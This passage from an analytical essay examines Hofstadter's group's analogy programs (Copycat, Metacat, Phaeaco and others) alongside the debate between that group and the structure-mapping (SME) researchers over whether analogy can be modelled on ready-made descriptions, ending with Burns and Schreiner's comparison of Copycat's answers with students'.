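"Hybrid" is therefore a more accurate description of Copycat than "neither symbolic nor connectionist", even if no one intended it to be one. The latter is reasonable as a description of how Copycat reaches an interpretation, but misleading for the whole program. A later analogy program called AMBR consists of many small agents, each with a symbolic part that holds a piece of knowledge and a connectionist part that calculates how relevant it is. A node in the Slipnet has much the same two parts, a named concept and a level of activation.

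Whether Copycat is GOFAI depends on how the term is defined. It clearly is if the term loosely means AI that people write by hand instead of training on data. Haugeland meant the theory that thinking is rational symbol manipulation. The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition rejects that theory, and Copycat mostly reflects the Center's view. The program connects the c in aabc with the i in ijkk because codelets proposed the connection and it survived competition with others, not because the program deduced that the letters correspond. Copycat best fits Haugeland's description afterward, when it translates its rule and applies it.

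## Harder cases among the group's other programs

Copycat builds and manipulates symbols without a central reasoner, a description that fits some of the group's other programs better than others. All the programs make random choices and use knowledge written mostly by people, so their results on the structure and origin tests are much the same, but they differ more on level and control.

| Program | Task | Structure | Level | Control | Origin |
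|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copycat | Letter-string puzzles | Yes | Mostly yes | Mostly no | Yes |
| Jumbo | Anagrams | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Tabletop | Matching objects across a table | Yes | Mostly yes | No | Yes |
| Letter Spirit | Designing an alphabet in one style | Yes | Mostly yes | Partly | Yes |
| Metacat | Letter-string puzzles, with explanations | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly yes |
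| Phaeaco | Visual puzzles | Yes | Partly | Mostly no | Mostly yes |

### Jumbo

Jumbo has codelets but no Slipnet. In *Metacat*, Marshall (1999) credits Jumbo with introducing the parallel terraced scan and an early form of temperature, but adds that it "did not attempt to model concepts at all".

Some of Jumbo's codelets join pieces together, for example s and h into the cluster sh, and then clusters and vowels into syllables. Others rearrange existing structures. Moving one boundary turns "week-nights" into "wee-knights", and swapping the opening consonants turns "pang-loss" into "lang-poss". A third kind breaks structures up, which the program needs because plausible syllables can combine into an implausible word. "Poo" and "eep" are both plausible syllables, but neither "pooeep" nor "eeppoo" looks much like an English word. When Jumbo has only a weak candidate and can't trace the problem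 to one piece, its temperature rises, and the Coderack receives codelets that look for something to break.

Jumbo passes the structure test, since its letters form clusters and its clusters form syllables. The level test is hard to apply because the program handles sh as a unit, but sh stands only for those two letters. On control, Jumbo is further from GOFAI than Copycat is, because it produces a candidate word without ever stating a rule and applying it.

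Jumbo is a purer example than Copycat of what Hofstadter meant by emergence, but it does much less because it cannot make analogies. To build a program that could, Hofstadter added a network of named concepts, and most of the argument for calling Copycat symbolic depends on that network.

### Tabletop

Robert French's Tabletop has the same main parts as Copycat but works on a simulated café table. A person touches an object on one side, and the program has to "do the same thing" from the other side. If the person touches a fork and the program has no fork, it may touch a spoon, because its Slipnet links the two closely. The layout also matters, so if a knife lay in the spot that matched the fork's, the program would be more likely to touch the knife instead.

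Nothing on the table changes, so Tabletop has no change to describe. Its answer is the object it matched with the one the person touched. Tabletop therefore does not need Copycat's last stage, translating an explicit rule, which was the part that most resembled GOFAI.

In *The subtlety of sameness*, French (1995) gives results from thousands of runs on several dozen related problems. He wanted to show that many random choices can add up to stable overall behavior, and the spread of results over that many runs is the right kind of evidence for this. But stability alone doesn't show that people would choose the same objects.

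Tabletop's labels have a weaker claim to meaning than Copycat's. The paper *Tabletop* describes the program's Slipnet as a network of fixed concepts. Copycat can use most of what there is to know about "successor", but there is far more to know about forks than that they go with spoons, and Tabletop has no experience of using one. Hofstadter's complaint that "water" was an empty label in SME applies here with some force. The "fork" node is still a symbol by Chalmers's definition, because people interpret it as standing for forks.

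*CRCC/FARG Publications*, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition's list of the group's books, describes French's model as an attempt to bridge the gap between classical top-down AI and newer bottom-up approaches. This claim is more modest than "neither symbolic nor connectionist" and easier to defend.

### Letter Spirit

In Letter Spirit, a person supplies a few lowercase letters in one style and the program designs the rest of the alphabet to match. According to the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition's *Letter Spirit* page, Gary McGraw wrote the part that recognizes letters, and John Rehling later wrote the first mostly complete version.

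Each letter is a set of line segments on a small grid. The grid has 56 segments, each either on or off, which allows 2⁵⁶ drawings, or about 72 quadrillion. Only a tiny share look like letters. Using the grid removes most of the work of vision, but the program still has to recognize that a certain set of segments is a b.

Rehling (2001) distinguishes what all a's have in common from what all the letters in a typeface have in common. If the f in the starting set has a crossbar that sticks out on only one side, a designer could easily do the same to the t. The s has no crossbar, so it would need a looser equivalent, and finding one is much like changing ijkk "in the same way" as aabc.

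Letter Spirit differs from Copycat mainly in its control. Rehling and Hofstadter, in *Letter Spirit*, describe a top-level loop that coordinates three modules. One creates letters, one judges how good they look, and one decides which to redo. Copycat has nothing so close to a central executive. The group could reply that human designers also deliberately draw, look and revise, so a model of design should include the loop. That seems right, but it means the group put some explicit control into a program when the task called for it.

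Letter Spirit's success is hard to measure because its own judging module determines when its letters are good enough. The vast majority of the human-made examples also come from one person, Hofstadter, according to an Indiana University page on these grid-based typefaces. He drew them in 1984 after buying his first Macintosh, and sixteen of them appear in Rehling's thesis.

### Metacat

James Marshall wrote Metacat as Hofstadter's doctoral student. It solves the same puzzles as Copycat, whose behavior he considered "too unconscious". On the puzzle with abc and xyz, Copycat often gets stuck at z, then rebuilds the same structures and gets stuck again. Marshall reports that this happens an average of nine times per run, and sometimes twenty or thirty times. People give up or try something else after a few attempts.

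Metacat keeps Copycat's main parts and adds three stores of information:

- The Temporal Trace lists the important events of a run in order. It records seven types of event, including new rules, slippages and dead ends.
- The Themespace holds "themes", which are explicit statements of the ideas behind the current interpretation. One theme, "String-Position: opposite", says that the left end of one string corresponds to the right end of the other.
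- The Episodic Memory keeps descriptions of answers and dead ends from one run to the next.

In one run on the xyz puzzle, Metacat used 1,558 codelets, and the Trace summarized their work in twelve events. Some codelets examine the Trace much as others examine the letters. If they find several similar dead ends, one may give negative activation to a theme that the dead ends share, such as the idea that letters in the same position correspond. This makes the idea harder to build on and the program more likely to read xyz backward. Chance still affects whether the codelet acts and which themes it suppresses.

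Metacat's themes change the answer to the level test because a single theme can stand for a pressure, which no single item in Copycat does. The theme "String-Position: opposite", for example, stands for an inclination to read a string backward, and the program can activate it, suppress it, store it and compare it with other themes.

Metacat's clearest advantage over Copycat is that it can compare answers. If abc changes to abd, one possible answer for xyz is wyz. The same answer is possible if rst changes to rsu, but it is better in the first case because a and z are at opposite ends of the alphabet, which gives a reason to treat abc and xyz as mirror images. Nothing similar connects rst with xyz. Copycat can attach only a final temperature to each answer. Metacat can store the theme "Alphabetic-Position: opposite" with the first answer but not the second, and then describe the difference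 in English.

The program's English is much less impressive than it looks. Marshall writes that the program has "no genuine linguistic ability whatsoever" and fills in prepared phrases, such as an excuse about leaving to "go get some more punch" when it gives up on a puzzle. Because he worried about the Eliza effect, he included a switch that replaces the chatty running commentary with neutral wording.

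Metacat can also start from an answer and try to justify it. Given the answer wyz, it may form one rule for the change from abc to abd and another for the change from xyz to wyz. It then lines up the two rules and works out which slippages would turn one into the other, in this case "rightmost" to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor". It activates the matching themes, and codelets rebuild the interpretation around them. Unlike the rebuilding, the comparison of explicit rules is ordinary symbolic AI.

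Marshall acknowledges that Metacat's results are fragile. In one comparison, Metacat ranked yyz above wyz as an answer to the abc and xyz puzzle. Yyz makes little sense because it treats the strings as mirror images but still moves the x forward through the alphabet. Metacat ranked it higher because the program happened to connect a with z in the yyz run but did not in the wyz run. Copycat, which has no insight into either answer, ranks the two correctly, with an average final temperature of 14 for wyz and 44 for yyz. Marshall also had to limit answer descriptions to five categories of theme, and he admits that the method for finding old answers would break down if the memory held many of them.

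Metacat's memory makes a small difference on the origin test. Marshall (2016) explains in *Metacat Home Page* that the program will not repeat an answer already in its memory if the strings and the rule are the same. Its past runs therefore affect what it does next, which is never true of Copycat. But Marshall still wrote the vocabulary the program uses to describe those runs.

Hofstadter's theory can accommodate most of this. He denied that symbol manipulation produces thoughts, but people can state and compare their thoughts, and Metacat's records are meant to model that conscious level. However, the records don't emerge in the way the theory requires, because Marshall decided which seven types of event count, how to score their importance and what form a theme can take. In a 2006 paper, Marshall wrote that Metacat includes "aspects of both symbolic and connectionist systems".

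### Phaeaco

Harry Foundalis's Phaeaco starts from pixels, whereas Copycat and Metacat receive letters and Letter Spirit receives a set of line segments. Phaeaco works on Bongard problems, named after the Russian computer scientist who devised the first hundred. Each problem shows six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to say what distinguishes the two sides. Hofstadter had sketched a program for these puzzles in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* but never built it.

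Foundalis (2006) presents Phaeaco as a general model of cognition inspired by Bongard problems. On his project web page, *Research on the Bongard Problems*, he calls these puzzles a gateway to the foundations of cognition, where he hoped to find principles as basic as Newton's laws are in physics.

One of the easiest problems has outlined shapes on one side and filled shapes on the other. Phaeaco solved it in all 50 of its runs, taking 3.0 seconds on average, and all eight people who tried it succeeded in about 5 seconds. In a harder problem, each picture on the left has one shape and each on the right has two. Phaeaco solved that one in 40 of 50 runs, averaging 7.7 seconds, while all twelve people succeeded in about 12 seconds. Phaeaco's speed depends on the computer, so the ratio between its times on the two problems is more informative than the times themselves. The second problem took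 it about 2.6 times as long as the first, close to the 2.4 times for people, but it failed in a fifth of its runs on a problem that every person solved. The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition reports that Phaeaco does well on some puzzles while "sometimes flopping hilariously" on others.

Phaeaco starts by processing pixels. A single pixel doesn't mean "triangle" or "outlined", so this early processing takes place below the level of concepts, as Chalmers's definition of a subsymbolic system requires. But the program's solutions describe properties that people can name, such as the number of shapes. By the level test, Phaeaco therefore shifts from subsymbolic to symbolic processing as it works.

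Starting from pixels makes less difference to the question of origin, because Foundalis still had to write the procedures that turn pixels into shapes. He was also interested in learning, and *A Generalization of Hebbian Learning in Perceptual and Conceptual Categorization* (Foundalis and Martínez, 2007) presents an algorithm that forms categories without labeled examples, based on the idea that connections grow stronger between things that are active together.

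The complaint that people prepare the input for analogy programs applies less to Phaeaco, which works from pixels and is not told which shapes a picture contains. But Foundalis considered the use of pixels the least important of the cognitive issues in his project. The pictures are also clean black-and-white drawings, so the program never has to pick a triangle out of shadows or clutter.

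## Can analogy be modelled on ready-made descriptions?

Unlike Phaeaco, most analogy programs only compare descriptions that a person has written. Hofstadter's group made this its main criticism of traditional AI. In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued that such programs leave out the most important part of making an analogy. SME was one of the paper's two main targets, and Forbus and colleagues replied in their 1998 paper.

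### The 1992 argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can describe a situation in many ways, and the right description depends partly on the analogy they are making.
2. Describing a situation and matching it with another therefore interact so closely that no model can separate them, even in principle.
3. A program that receives finished descriptions only does the matching.
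4. Such a program therefore skips the hard part of analogy and gives a distorted picture of human thought.

One of the paper's examples is DNA. In a passage reproduced in Moson's *Chapter 4 Salient Sentences*, Chalmers and colleagues grant that a person probably has a single rich store of knowledge about DNA in long-term memory. But different analogies draw on different parts of it. Someone comparing DNA with a zipper uses the fact that its two strands separate, while someone comparing it with a recipe uses the order of the units along a strand and can ignore the second strand.

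Analogies also affect what people notice. The paper mentions people who understood the Iran-Contra affair, a 1980s scandal over secret American arms sales, by comparing it to Watergate. Anyone who thinks of Watergate will probably look for a cover-up and ask what the president knew.

Chalmers and colleagues expected other researchers to say that building descriptions was too hard to study yet, and that a separate "representation module" could do it later. They rejected this defense because the module would have to choose the relevant facts before anyone knew which analogy the facts were for.

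The passages in Moson's notes also trace the problem to Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, and describe symbolic representations as "somewhat rigid, black-and-white entities" that cannot easily shift with context. Copycat is a counterexample, since it revises its discrete bonds and groups when the context changes. A symbolic description is rigid if the program has no way to revise it. Many programs in 1992 had this limitation, but it does not follow from using symbols.

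### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON, the paper's other main target, is a program by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues that finds scientific laws in tables of numbers. One law it found is Kepler's third, which relates a planet's distance from the sun (*D*) to the time it takes to orbit (*P*).

BACON uses a few simple rules. If two quantities rise together, it divides one by the other, and if one rises as the other falls, it multiplies them. When a result is the same in every row, BACON has found a law. The table shows the steps using modern values, with the earth's distance and period set to 1.

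| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so BACON divides them. *D*/*P* falls as *D* rises, so it multiplies those two and gets *D*²/*P*. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies them and gets *D*³/*P*², which is constant.

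Kepler had to pick the data in this table out of the many kinds he had, and he could interpret them in many ways. He had earlier tried to explain the spacing of the planets by fitting regular solids between their orbits. The 1992 paper, as quoted in Harkness, *Salient Sentence Summary*, accuses BACON's creators of "20-20 hindsight" because they picked and arranged the data knowing what Kepler had found.

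The criticism is right if BACON is meant to show how Kepler made his discovery, because choosing the two columns of data was most of Kepler's problem. BACON does show that a few general rules can find a law in clean data.

### How structure mapping works

Structure-mapping theory, the basis of SME, treats analogy as an alignment between two descriptions. The familiar situation is the base and the one it helps explain is the target. Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate the theory with a story about three animals. In the base, Fido chased Fluffy, so Fluffy hid. In the target, Fluffy chased Squeaky. In a simple notation, the descriptions are:

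- Base: CAUSE(CHASE(Fido, Fluffy), HIDE(Fluffy))
- Target: CHASE(Fluffy, Squeaky)

SME can match the two CHASE statements because they contain the same relation. Under the theory's rule of *parallel connectivity*, if two statements match, the things that fill the same roles in them must match too. The chasers, Fido and Fluffy, therefore match, and so do the animals they chased, Fluffy and Squeaky.

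Fluffy appears in both descriptions, so a program that matched objects by similarity would pair her with herself. The *one-to-one* rule forbids this because each item can have only one partner, and the Fluffy in the base is already paired with Squeaky.

The base also includes a fact missing from the target, that the chase made Fluffy hide. SME replaces Fluffy with her counterpart, Squeaky, and produces the *candidate inference* that Squeaky hid because of the chase. The inference may be false, and SME leaves the checking to another process.

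The theory's remaining principle, *systematicity*, is the preference for connected systems of relations, especially ones held together by causes. Gentner and Forbus show this with a large beaker and a small vial joined by a pipe, which they compare with warm coffee and an ice cube joined by a metal bar. The beaker has both a greater pressure and a greater diameter than the vial, and the coffee has a greater temperature than the ice cube. Either the pressure difference or the diameter difference could match the temperature difference. SME chooses pressure because the pressure difference causes the water to flow and the diameter difference does not. It then infers that the temperature difference causes heat to flow.

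This description also includes a misleading similarity, since water and coffee are both liquids. SME first generates every local match it can find, including this one. It drops the pair when it combines the matches into consistent groups, because water has to correspond to heat, the other thing that flows.

Checking every possible combination would take exponentially longer as the descriptions grew. SME saves time by starting only from identical or nearly identical relations and then merging the best groups first. This is fast but does not always find the best match. Hofstadter complained in 1995 that SME's exhaustive search was psychologically implausible, but Forbus and colleagues point out that they had described the faster method in 1990.

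In the 1992 paper, Chalmers and colleagues made the more serious complaint that whoever writes a description for SME has to make many somewhat arbitrary choices, and the result depends heavily on them. In every published example, they wrote, the choices were just right for the intended analogy. They discussed the comparison between an atom and the solar system, for which a person had already decided to mention attraction and revolving and to leave out nearly everything else about the sun, such as its age and composition.

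Forbus and colleagues reply that SME's descriptions usually include irrelevant facts and misleading matches, such as the diameters and the two liquids in the heat example. These make the task harder than Chalmers and colleagues suggested, but still much easier than starting with everything a person knows about coffee. A few distractors chosen by the researcher who wrote the description are weak evidence that SME could cope with the rest of that knowledge.

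### PHINEAS

Forbus and colleagues had better evidence in PHINEAS, a program that Brian Falkenhainer wrote in the late 1980s. The program learns to explain physical events by analogy and uses SME as a component.

In one run, PHINEAS receives a description of how temperatures change when someone puts a hot brick in cold water. It first tries to explain the change with its stored physical theories, but none of them is about heat, so it searches its stored examples for similar behaviour and finds one in which liquid flowed until two pressures were equal.

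SME compares the two cases, pairs pressure with temperature, and carries over the explanation. PHINEAS now has a theory of a new process, which it labels PROCESS-1 and a person would call heat flow. But the theory has gaps, since it is not clear what corresponds to the liquid or what path the heat takes from the brick to the water.

PHINEAS fills these gaps using its background knowledge, which includes the facts that a fluid path is a kind of connection and that an object immersed in a liquid is touching it, so contact can serve as the path. It can also make further comparisons. Once the theory is complete enough to test, PHINEAS simulates it to check whether it would produce the original temperature changes. Falkenhainer called this alternation between matching and filling in details the "map/analyze cycle".

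PHINEAS therefore adds to its description of the brick because of the analogy it is making, using a separate, general-purpose matcher. Forbus and colleagues call this a "solid refutation" of the claim that such a system cannot flexibly build its own representations. They were also annoyed that Chalmers and colleagues had cited the 1989 paper on SME but ignored PHINEAS, which that paper discusses.

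It does refute that claim, but people still did some important work for PHINEAS in advance. The program finds stored examples through an index of behaviors, such as two quantities approaching each other. That category already describes what the brick and the liquid have in common. Forbus and colleagues admit that the index is the least psychologically plausible part of the program, though they think it might suit an expert's memory.

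### Perception and matching as separate parts

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Forbus and colleagues accept that a comparison can change how people see the things they are comparing, and they cite an experiment by Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Gentner as evidence. People saw a drawing of a creature whose hand had three clear prongs and a bump that might be a fourth. They said that both creatures had three prongs when they compared it with a three-pronged creature, and that both had four when they compared it with a four-pronged one.

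That is good evidence that descriptions depend on the analogy. Forbus and colleagues deny that this dependence makes describing and comparing inseparable. They note that the lungs and the circulation of the blood also depend on each other, yet physiologists have learned a great deal by studying them separately.

They sketch how separate parts could produce the result with the prongs. Early vision would record only some bumps. Comparing these with the three-pronged creature would suggest that there are three prongs, and visual search would then find three bumps of about the same size and group them. This was only a proposal, although co-author Ronald Ferguson had simulated a related visual task with a program called MAGI. It uses SME to find symmetry by comparing a description with itself.

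Copycat itself counts against the stronger claim. Mitchell's 1993 book divides the program into parts that build descriptions and parts that compare them, and explains how they interact, so the two processes are separable at least in the group's own model of them.

Forbus and colleagues also complain that Copycat, which starts from letters rather than images, does not perceive very much. Chalmers and colleagues had acknowledged that its processing fell far short of real perception. Much human analogy begins when something reminds a person of a past situation, but Copycat never has to retrieve one from memory, because it is given both situations at the start.

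SME's researchers modeled reminding with a program called MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen". It makes a quick, crude comparison with everything in memory, then runs SME on the few best candidates. Experiments suggest that reminding depends mostly on superficial similarity, whereas people judge a comparison more by its relations once they have both situations in mind. This is a good reason to treat reminding and matching as different processes. But Chalmers and colleagues had denied that perception and matching are different processes, and the experiments don't show that they are.

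### Slippage and identical relations

Hofstadter's group considered Copycat more flexible than SME because its concepts can slip, while SME normally requires relations to be identical. Forbus and colleagues answer that setting the Slipnet's links and depths by hand is the same practice that the 1992 paper condemned.

They invented a puzzle to show the difference. If abc changes to abd, what should "Mercury, Venus, Earth" change to? The choices are "Mercury, Venus, Mars" and "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter". Most people would choose Mars, the next planet out. Copycat could not solve this even with a full set of facts about planets, because it would also need a link between alphabetical order and distance from the sun. They say SME could find that link itself if both descriptions used a relation such as "greater than".

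This is an advantage, but the example also shows how much the answer depends on the description. If the facts given for each choice include only which planets are farther out than others, Jupiter fits as well as Mars, because both are farther out than Earth. Someone has to add that Mars comes immediately after Earth, or supply the whole sequence of planets.

Another of Forbus and colleagues' examples has the same weakness. SME would not match "Fred is louder than Gina" with "Bruno is bigger than Peewee" if the descriptions used the relations LOUDER and BIGGER. It would match them if the descriptions were written as "Fred's loudness is greater than Gina's" and "Bruno's size is greater than Peewee's", because SME treats loudness and size as dimensions, not relations, and can pair different dimensions. Forbus and colleagues present this as a source of flexibility, but it helps only after someone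 has noticed that both statements are about having more of something. Chalmers and colleagues would say that making the analogy consists mostly of noticing this.

One way SME's researchers can make the program do more of this work is to have it look for a more general relation that covers both of the original ones. For "Fido raced around after Fluffy" and "Mary repeatedly texted Fred", Gentner and Forbus suggest "pursuing". The program needs a hierarchy of concepts to find the general relation, much as Copycat needs its Slipnet. Forbus and colleagues argue that a hierarchy is less arbitrary because it has other uses, so a researcher can't simply adjust it until one analogy works. That is a fair point, and it would apply equally to a Slipnet built for another purpose.

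### One matcher for every subject

Forbus and colleagues argue that if perception and matching were inseparable, no general theory of analogy could succeed, because perceiving letters is so different from perceiving planets or tableware. Yet SME works on stories, physics problems and geometric figures with the same matching process, and ACME and several other models are also general. The most striking analogies carry ideas from one subject to another, which a program limited to letters cannot do.

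They see two dangers in writing a model for one subject. The model may depend on some peculiarity of that subject, and the programmer may be tempted to adjust the model until it behaves well. They see Copycat's handling of the group ttt as an example. By their account, the program can describe ttt as a group of three or as a group of t's, but not both, so it cannot match ttt with another group in both respects. People do this easily and prefer a match when the groups have more in common.

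Hofstadter's group would say that letters are only the material and that its theory is in the codelets, the activation and the temperature. The later programs Tabletop and Metacat partly support this, since they reuse the same main parts. But French had to write new concepts and codelets for Tabletop, whereas SME's users only have to write new descriptions. Both sides could claim generality, but in different senses, because the group had a general design for building programs and SME was a single general program.

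### For and against microdomains

Chalmers and colleagues wanted a model that built its own descriptions, but they knew that nobody could yet build one for the real world, because a program would first need something like human vision and hearing. They therefore used an artificial world small enough for a program to handle the whole process, from raw material to finished analogy. They thought it was better to model all of analogy in a tiny domain than one stage of it in a domain that only looked large.

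Hofstadter and his colleagues thought SME's domains were tiny too. Hofstadter wrote that researchers like Holyoak and Thagard shrink each real situation by hand into "a tiny, frozen caricature of itself". Readers could miss this because of the Eliza effect, the tendency to read more understanding into a program's words than is there, but nobody would mistake a Copycat letter string like ijkk for the real world.

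Forbus and colleagues agree that a detailed model of a microdomain can be very illuminating, but they draw a warning from Blocks World, a simplified world of toy blocks that many AI researchers used in the 1970s. Vision programs for it took perfect line drawings as input, and some relied on every line being straight and ending at a clear corner. These programs often failed on anything else because the researchers had simplified away part of the problem they wanted to solve.

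They also deny that SME's domains are smaller, and count the contents of Copycat and PHINEAS to prove it.

| | Copycat | PHINEAS |
|---|---|---|
| Relational concepts available | 26 | 174 |
| Objects in a sample problem | 9 | 11 |
| Relations in the sample problem | 15 | 88 |

The sample problem for Copycat is the simple one with abc and ijk, and the one for PHINEAS is about heat. The counts for Copycat include relations that it built and later discarded. Overall, the counts show that SME can work with larger descriptions than the 1992 paper suggested. They are much less informative about whether a person or the program built the descriptions, since a program could receive 88 relations from a person or build 15 itself.

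A microdomain does some of the filtering that Chalmers and colleagues considered essential to perception. They criticized BACON because it was given the two useful columns of data, which Kepler had to find among a mass of irrelevant data. Copycat's microdomain leaves out the shapes and sounds of letters, so the program never has to ignore them. Copycat must still determine whether the doubled letters in aabc and ijkk matter and which way to read each string, while SME makes no such choices about its input. The microdomain therefore keeps part of the problem that interested Hofstadter, but a good answer to a letter puzzle is weak evidence that the same mechanism could sort through what a person knows about DNA.

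### Understanding an analogy and thinking of one

Morrison and Dietrich (1995), in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*, argue that the two sides were explaining different things. They distinguish comprehension, which is understanding an analogy somebody else has made, from production, which is thinking of one. A student who hears that an atom is like the solar system has to comprehend the analogy, whereas the physicist Ernest Rutherford had to produce it. Morrison and Dietrich say that SME is a model of comprehension.

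This would explain an odd part of the quarrel. Chalmers and colleagues write that SME "is said to discover" the analogy between the atom and the solar system. Forbus and colleagues reply that they never said so, because discovering it would also require retrieving the solar system from memory. Morrison and Dietrich agree that the accusation was mistaken, but they also blame Gentner, whose early papers did not make clear which of the two tasks her theory covered. Morrison and Dietrich think the criticism of BACON was apt, since its creators presented it as a model of discovery.

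They describe structure mapping as a "horizontal" theory because it looks for what analogies on every subject have in common. They call Hofstadter's theory "vertical" because it follows a single analogy up from the raw material. A complete theory would need both, since each program lacks what the other has. SME does not explain where its descriptions come from, and nobody had shown how to extend Copycat to analogies on practically any subject.

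The horizontal and vertical views help explain the dispute, but comprehension and production do not match the two programs neatly. A listener who hears that DNA is like a zipper still has to work out which facts about DNA are relevant, so comprehension also involves building a description. Copycat does not produce analogies in Morrison and Dietrich's sense, which involves connecting something observed with something recalled, because it is given both strings and asked to treat them alike. Morrison and Dietrich say only that Copycat captures the construction of descriptions "in a vague way".

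Their distinction does not resolve the whole disagreement. Chalmers and colleagues claimed both that SME omits something and that nobody could ever add the missing part as a separate module. Whether the second claim is true does not depend on which task SME models.

### Which premises hold up

Both sides accept, correctly, that a good description depends on the analogy. But it does not follow that perception and matching are inseparable even in principle. PHINEAS and Mitchell's analysis of Copycat both show how separate processes can keep influencing each other.

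A weaker claim does follow, namely that no module could process a situation once and produce a short description that would serve every later analogy. Forbus and colleagues call a model with such a fixed sequence a straw man, and prefer one in which the program alternates between describing and comparing. But many of SME's early demonstrations did follow that sequence, with a person writing the descriptions instead of a module. French's later review, *The computational modeling of analogy making*, puts the 1992 position more mildly. It lists the usual stages of analogy, such as finding a source and mapping it to the target, and says that he and his coauthors wanted to add the building of descriptions and interaction among the processes. This milder position is reasonable, and PHINEAS already satisfied much of it.

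The complaint that ready-made descriptions skip the hard part was largely right about SME in 1992 but has become less accurate. Gentner and Forbus say people wrote most of SME's inputs in the early research, and that over the past two decades other programs have computed most of them. CogSketch, for instance, takes sketches, copied slides or the output of trained computer-vision systems. It divides shapes into edges and works out relations such as "above", "inside" and "touching", which SME then compares.

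CogSketch is close to the representation module that Chalmers and colleagues ruled out. It uses the same kinds of description for several tasks, including geometric analogies, finding the odd one out, and Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a grid of patterns. A model using CogSketch scored at the 61st percentile on Raven's test. Nobody prepared a separate description for each problem, so the charge of 20-20 hindsight is weak here. But the test uses clean geometric patterns, and people still chose the kinds of relation that CogSketch can compute.

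SME is now also part of Companion, a larger system that has learned to play games and solve textbook problems. Companion also learns from reading, in some experiments with the help of a large language model. Gentner and Forbus still call SME a symbolic model, even when trained networks supply its inputs. Geoscience students in Britain or America may have used SME without knowing it, because CogSketch worksheets use it to compare a student's drawing with the instructor's and give advice about the differences.

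Both sides relied on handwritten concepts. Hofstadter's group reused the same ones for every puzzle, so it had less freedom than SME's researchers to adjust the input to get a desired answer. But the group also invented most of the puzzles, so it could choose ones that suited its concepts.

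## Introspection as a method and the evidence offered for it

Hofstadter and Mitchell chose Copycat's concepts and puzzles largely by asking themselves what felt natural. Critics often call this habit introspection and object to it as a whole, but the word covers at least four separate activities:

- Hofstadter watched his own thinking to get ideas for a model.
- He collected slips and anecdotes that seemed to show how other people think.
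- He and Mitchell set the numbers inside Copycat by intuition.
- Mitchell compared the program's answers with other people's.

Comparing the program with other people is the only one of these activities that could show that Copycat is wrong about people in general, and it is not really introspection.

### Where intuition entered the work

Hofstadter began his first project, on number sequences, by observing how he tried to solve such problems himself, including his wrong turns. Introspection also shaped parts of Copycat. Hofstadter and Mitchell observe that when a creative person faces something new, a few concepts that "fit like a glove" come to mind without a crowd of irrelevant ones. The Workspace's single view of a puzzle is based on a similar observation about conscious experience.

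Most readers can check both observations against their own experience and will probably agree with them. But they describe only what reaches awareness. If people unconsciously considered every possible pairing, as ACME does, and then suppressed all but the best ones, their experience might be the same.

Anecdotes played a similar part, including one about people who understood the Iran-Contra affair by thinking of Watergate. Hofstadter also collected slips of the tongue, which have one advantage over deliberate reports because the speaker isn't trying to illustrate a theory. If someone says "clut" when they mean "close" or "shut", that is some evidence that both words were active at once. But the collector chooses which errors to write down, so a collection can show that a kind of error happens, not how often. Copycat doesn't speak, so slips of the tongue could not test it directly.

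Intuition affects Copycat's behavior most directly through the program's numerical values. The clearest example is conceptual depth, which Hofstadter and Mitchell set according to what they had "noticed" about good insights. They call the depths a ranking of "best-bet" concepts. When Copycat rates an insightful answer highly, the rating therefore partly reflects Hofstadter and Mitchell's taste.

The program's head start for sameness bonds is another example. Hofstadter and Mitchell present it as obvious that people are "clearly quicker" to see that two neighbors are identical, though a reaction-time experiment could test this.

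Every modeler sets some numbers by hand. When Burns and Holyoak ran ACME on letter strings, they kept the numerical settings already used in models of other subjects, so they could not tune those settings to the puzzles. They did change which matches ACME favored from one run to the next. Copycat's conceptual depths have no comparable outside check.

### Comparing Copycat with students

Hofstadter and Mitchell say they carried out many formal and informal surveys of people's answers to their puzzles. The standard puzzle, in which abc changes to abd and the solver must change ijk in the same way, is a poor test of a model because almost everyone answers ijl, as would any program that could state the usual rule and apply it. Puzzles on which people disagree are more informative because a model can get the proportion of people who give each answer wrong.

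In two such puzzles, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change kji or mrrjjj in the same way. Mitchell gave the kji puzzle to 10 people and the mrrjjj puzzle to 32. *Analogy and Representation* (Burns and Schreiner, 1992) reports that she found Copycat could produce people's most common answers but not their full range. The frequencies of the answers it could produce also clearly differed from people's.

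Bruce Burns and Maureen Schreiner, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, repeated the comparison with 140 psychology students. Each student solved both puzzles and chose one best answer to each, with no time limit. Sixty-six began with kji and 74 with mrrjjj. The table gives the most common answers to the puzzle each student solved first.

| Puzzle | Answer | Reading | Students |
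|---|---|---|---|
| kji | kjh | The string runs backward, so replace the last letter by its predecessor | 24 of 66 (36%) |
| kji | kjj | Replace the last letter by its successor | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| mrrjjj | mrrkkk | Replace the last group by its successor | 34 of 74 (46%) |
| mrrjjj | mrrjjk | Replace the last letter by its successor | 11 of 74 (15%) |

A third common answer to kji was lji, which replaces the first letter with its successor. Copycat's main answers to both puzzles matched the students'.

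Burns and Schreiner then compared the students' frequencies with those from a thousand runs of Copycat on each puzzle, leaving out every answer that Copycat could not produce. They found no statistically significant difference on either puzzle (χ² = 2.65 with 3 degrees of freedom for kji, and 2.79 with 4 for mrrjjj). If students followed Copycat's frequencies, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 45% of the time for kji and 59% for mrrjjj. Burns and Schreiner call the program's results "remarkably close" to the students'.

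This is the best numerical evidence for Copycat as a model of people, better than Mitchell's own, but it is still fairly weak. A test on fewer than 75 people can easily miss a moderate difference, so failing to find one does not show that the frequencies are equal. The comparison also covers only people whose answers fell within Copycat's range.

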